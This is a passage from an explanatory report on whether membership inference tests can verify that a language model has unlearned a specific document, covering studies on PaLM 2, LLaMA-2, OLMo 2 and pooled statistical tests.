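The retrained model's scores are well above zero because it can guess some continuations and answers without the articles. Gradient ascent came closest to retraining on PrivLeak, but only by destroying the model, which could no longer answer questions even about the retained articles. NPO, which makes the forgotten texts less probable while limiting other changes, almost eliminated verbatim copying. But its PrivLeak of 105.8 implies an AUC of about 97%, so the forgotten articles were nearly as easy to recognise after unlearning as before.

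A tester could calculate the verbatim score for one article, but would need to know how well retrained models continue that article. The published averages don't show this. If a model reproduced one article in 100 perfectly and scored 20 on each of the others, its average would be 20.8, the same as the retrained model's.

### Single texts after fine-tuning

The tests that build a separate rule for each example work well on fine-tuned models. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,300 prompts and responses, passing over the data 15 times. They had created 300 of these examples: 100 random strings, 100 invented private details (such as Jane Doe's salary), and 100 false answers (such as one about the moon containing cheddar cheese). After fine-tuning, the model could reproduce all 300 responses.

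They trained 20 models with these examples and 20 without, then made the first 20 unlearn one group of 100 at a time. Half of the models supplied U-LiRA's two curves and the other half served as targets. When the models unlearned by training further on the retain set, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% throughout ten passes for the private details and the false answers, and fell lower only for the random strings. Gradient ascent did not hide the examples either.

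These examples were unusually easy to test. Nothing else in the training data gives Jane Doe's salary, so a model that never trained on that example has little chance of predicting it. Each curve also came from only ten models, so its estimated spread could easily be off by a quarter.

Wang and colleagues tested a more natural case. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on BBC news articles published after the model's release, then used exact unlearning to remove about a third of them. Their IAM test separated the retained articles from the removed ones with an AUC of 93.55%, compared with 92.99% for LiRA and 87.46% for a plain loss test. A classifier that used only the articles' text reached 54.11%, so almost all of the difference came from training.

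The only shadow model was CroissantLLM, which is smaller and has a different design and training data. This is encouraging for testers who cannot train a close copy of the company's model. But an AUC of 93.55% is an average over many articles. After exact retraining, the mean IAM score was 0.33 for removed articles and 0.84 for retained ones, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.22. An article with a score of 0.6 could plausibly belong to either group.

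Wang and colleagues also tried two ways of faking a deletion without changing the weights. One put an instruction before each article telling the model to respond as if it did not know the BBC dataset. The other put a corrupted copy of the article before it. The supposedly forgotten articles still had mean IAM scores of 0.90 and 0.91. Even if the model declined to discuss an article, the probabilities it gave to the article's tokens still showed that it had trained on the text. The test therefore needs those probabilities, which some chat services do not provide.

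### Single documents after pretraining

A model would have learned from the rider's post during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge collection of text. Early studies reported AUCs of about 80% for detecting pretraining documents, but many of them compared those documents with ones written after the training data ended, which is unreliable. When Duan and colleagues compared similar documents in 2024, the usual tests often barely beat guessing. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) still describes the problem as known to be difficult.

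Those tests used few or no shadow models, so a stronger test might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, checked this by pretraining more than 4,000 models on web text. They used 128 shadow models for each LiRA attack. In the main experiment, each model passed over its data once, with about 20 training tokens per weight:

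| Weights in the model | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 59.2% |
| 85 million | 69.9% |
| 140 million | 68.3% |
| 302 million | 68.9% |
| 489 million | 54.7% |
| 604 million | 65.4% |
| 1,018 million | 55.3% |

The stronger test clearly beat guessing, but no AUC reached 70%. Doubling the number of shadow models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so a lack of shadow models does not explain this. The AUC varied unevenly with model size, which surprised the researchers. The training settings may be part of the reason, because larger models were consistently easier to attack when all sizes trained on the same amount of data.

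LiRA's decisions about individual documents were also unstable. For many training documents, its chance of recognising them was close to 50%, and it varied enough between runs that changing the order of batches could reverse the decision.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to the comparison that matters for a deletion. AI2 has published the data, the training order and the intermediate versions of OLMo 2 1B. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining but replaced a small part of the data with other documents:

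1. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents that were similar in source, length and difficulty.
2. They flipped a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert into the training data and which to hold out.
3. They trained a model on the altered data. AI2's own model, which had the same starting point and the same data everywhere else, showed what would have happened without the inserted documents. In unlearning, this would be the retrained model.
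4. They measured how much more probable each document was under their model than under AI2's, and compared the result with that of its held-out partner.

The main analysis used 4,832 pairs whose documents were absent from the earlier training data and which appeared only once in the new training data. Inserting a document raised the log-probability of its tokens by an average of 0.0221 relative to its partner, or about 2.2% in probability per token. At that rate, a 500-token post becomes about 60,000 times more probable as a whole.

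The probabilities of documents that neither model had trained on changed by similar amounts, so a factor of 60,000 is weaker evidence than it seems. Their model gave held-out arXiv papers a log-probability 0.0421 higher per token than AI2's model did, probably because it had trained on many other arXiv papers. Inserting a particular arXiv paper added only 0.0232. A tester who attributed the whole change to training on the paper being tested would wrongly conclude that the company had used papers it had never used.

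The quality of the comparison model also matters:

| What the tester compares the model with | AUC for one document |
|---|---|
| Nothing (best of several tests) | 56.6% |
| The published model from before the last stage | 60.3% |
| A model trained on the same data as AI2's in a different order | 74.5% |
| AI2's model with the same order | 76.7% |

Even in the last case, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate. Adjusting for the random variation between tokens raised the detection rate to 8.8%.

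If these figures applied to the rider's post, and she thought the company was equally likely to have kept or deleted it, a positive result would raise the probability that the company kept the post from 50% to 79%. But the test would come back negative for 96% of kept posts, and a negative result would raise the probability of deletion only from 50% to 51%.

Some kinds of document were easier to detect. With a separate cut-off for each source, the test detected 52.0% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The rider's post might be more like the Stack Exchange posts. But these figures still depend on the tester having AI2's exact comparison model and plenty of similar posts that the company has not used.

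### Why fine-tuning leaves clearer traces

The fine-tuning results do not carry over to pretraining, and repetition is one reason. Each PaLM 2 example was one of 1,300, and the model trained on it 15 times. Each document in the OLMo experiment filled about two of 12.2 million chunks of text, usually once. When Banaei and colleagues inserted several copies of the same arXiv papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies:

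| Copies in the training data | Papers caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The percentages for repeated papers are rough, because they come from only about 100 pairs each.

In the study of LiRA on web text, Hayes and colleagues found the same tendency when they repeated the whole dataset. For a small model, the AUC was 62.0% after one pass over all the data and 74.4% after two passes over half of it, although the total amount of training was the same. For a larger model, the AUC rose from 57.3% to 79.7% with ten passes.

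Fine-tuning also gives the tester a good ready-made comparison model, because the model from before fine-tuning is often public and has not trained on the new data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses this model as its reference and looks only at tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. When the top prediction is right, both models usually give the correct token a high probability, so they differ little. A pretrained model has no such reference unless the developer has published an earlier version, and in the OLMo experiment the earlier version was a poor reference.

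Later training can also overwrite a document's effect. Banaei and colleagues compared 24 saved versions of their model and found that documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their highest measured effect. Documents inserted later kept a larger share, but their effect was smaller to begin with because the training steps were smaller by then. The two trends nearly cancelled, so the effects of early and late documents were about equally visible at the end.

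A company cannot rely on further training to remove a document's effect. Banaei and colleagues gave both models the further training that turns OLMo into a chat assistant, and 89% of the average effect remained.

TOFU and MUSE also test deletion from fine-tuned models, and their "retrained" models are fine-tuned again from the same pretrained model. Their results are relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' messages, but much less relevant to deleting the rider's post from a model pretrained on a copy of the web.

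### Completing a text that is no longer in the data

If a model can complete a long passage word for word, that seems to prove that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by removing passages and retraining:

1. They trained models with between 350 million and 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
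2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the passages whose next 25 tokens it produced exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 passages.
3. They removed every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the rest and repeated the test.

The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the removed passages. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for some of these passages and found near-copies of each one. Others were predictable, such as a list of Roman numerals. When the researchers removed every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, about 1% of the completions remained, and a larger share of these were simple patterns.

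*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the removal on OLMo-2-1B with 1,000 memorised passages. Many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in countless slightly different copies.

A completion is therefore weaker evidence of a failed deletion than it looks. Suppose a model that kept these passages would complete nearly all of them, while a model retrained without the exact copies would complete 40%. A completion is then only 2.5 times as likely from the model that kept them as from the retrained one. With the strictest filter, it is about 100 times as likely, but the company would have to remove much more text, including text by other people. Zhang and colleagues rejected membership tests as proof but made an exception for long, unusual passages. That exception still seems reasonable if nobody has published a near-copy.

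A dishonest company could also train a model on altered copies of a text instead of the text itself. Liu and colleagues made up to 2,000 altered versions of a text of about 1,000 characters. In one experiment, they replaced half the tokens with random ones, using different replacements in each version. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with half a billion weights could complete the original word for word. A search of the training data for long matching passages would have found nothing.

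The opposite error is more likely for an ordinary document. In the web-text study, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that LiRA most strongly identified as training data, 713 of them correctly, and estimated how often the model would reproduce each one from its opening. A tester would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing even the easiest of the 713 to reproduce. If the rider's post were like these, the model would fail to complete it whether or not the company had deleted it.

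### Pooling the evidence

Testers often combine many measurements because one document gives so little evidence. One way is to use more of the document. In the OLMo experiment, the AUC for long arXiv papers was 58.7% with the first 16 tokens and 72.6% with the first 4,096. Using the rest of each paper added almost nothing. Averaging over more tokens reduces the noise from individual tokens, but it cannot show how much the model's predictions for a paper would have changed if that paper had not been in the training data.

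Combining documents works much better. Suppose an author has n published posts and can pair each one with a similar unpublished post. If d is the average difference within a pair, divided by its standard deviation, a test with a 5% false positive rate has an 80% chance of detecting that a company trained on all the published posts when

n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)².

Banaei and colleagues found an effect size of d = 0.71 for documents inserted once, which means about 13 pairs are needed. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was the published model from before the last training stage. An author who plans ahead can write two similar posts each time and flip a coin to decide which to publish. This works for the same reason that a random canary does.

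Without a good match, pooling can make an error more likely. Banaei and colleagues took groups of 13 arXiv papers that neither model had trained on and compared them with unused Stack Exchange posts. The test misidentified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The model had improved on arXiv papers in general, and adding more papers does not average out an error that they all share.

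Pooling also gives up the answer about any one document. Wang and colleagues note that audits of whole datasets can miss cases where unlearning works on some examples and fails on others. We can estimate how serious this is for an author who asks a company to delete 20 posts. If the company keeps k of them, the average signal is k/20 of its full size, so the test detects the failure with probability Φ(0.71k/√20 − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

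| Posts the company kept | Chance that the pooled test detects it |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 94% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 1 | 7% |
| None | 5% |

The calculation assumes that the differences within pairs vary equally for kept and deleted posts. If the company deleted every post except the one about the fall, the pooled test would be barely more likely to flag the company than if it had deleted all 20.
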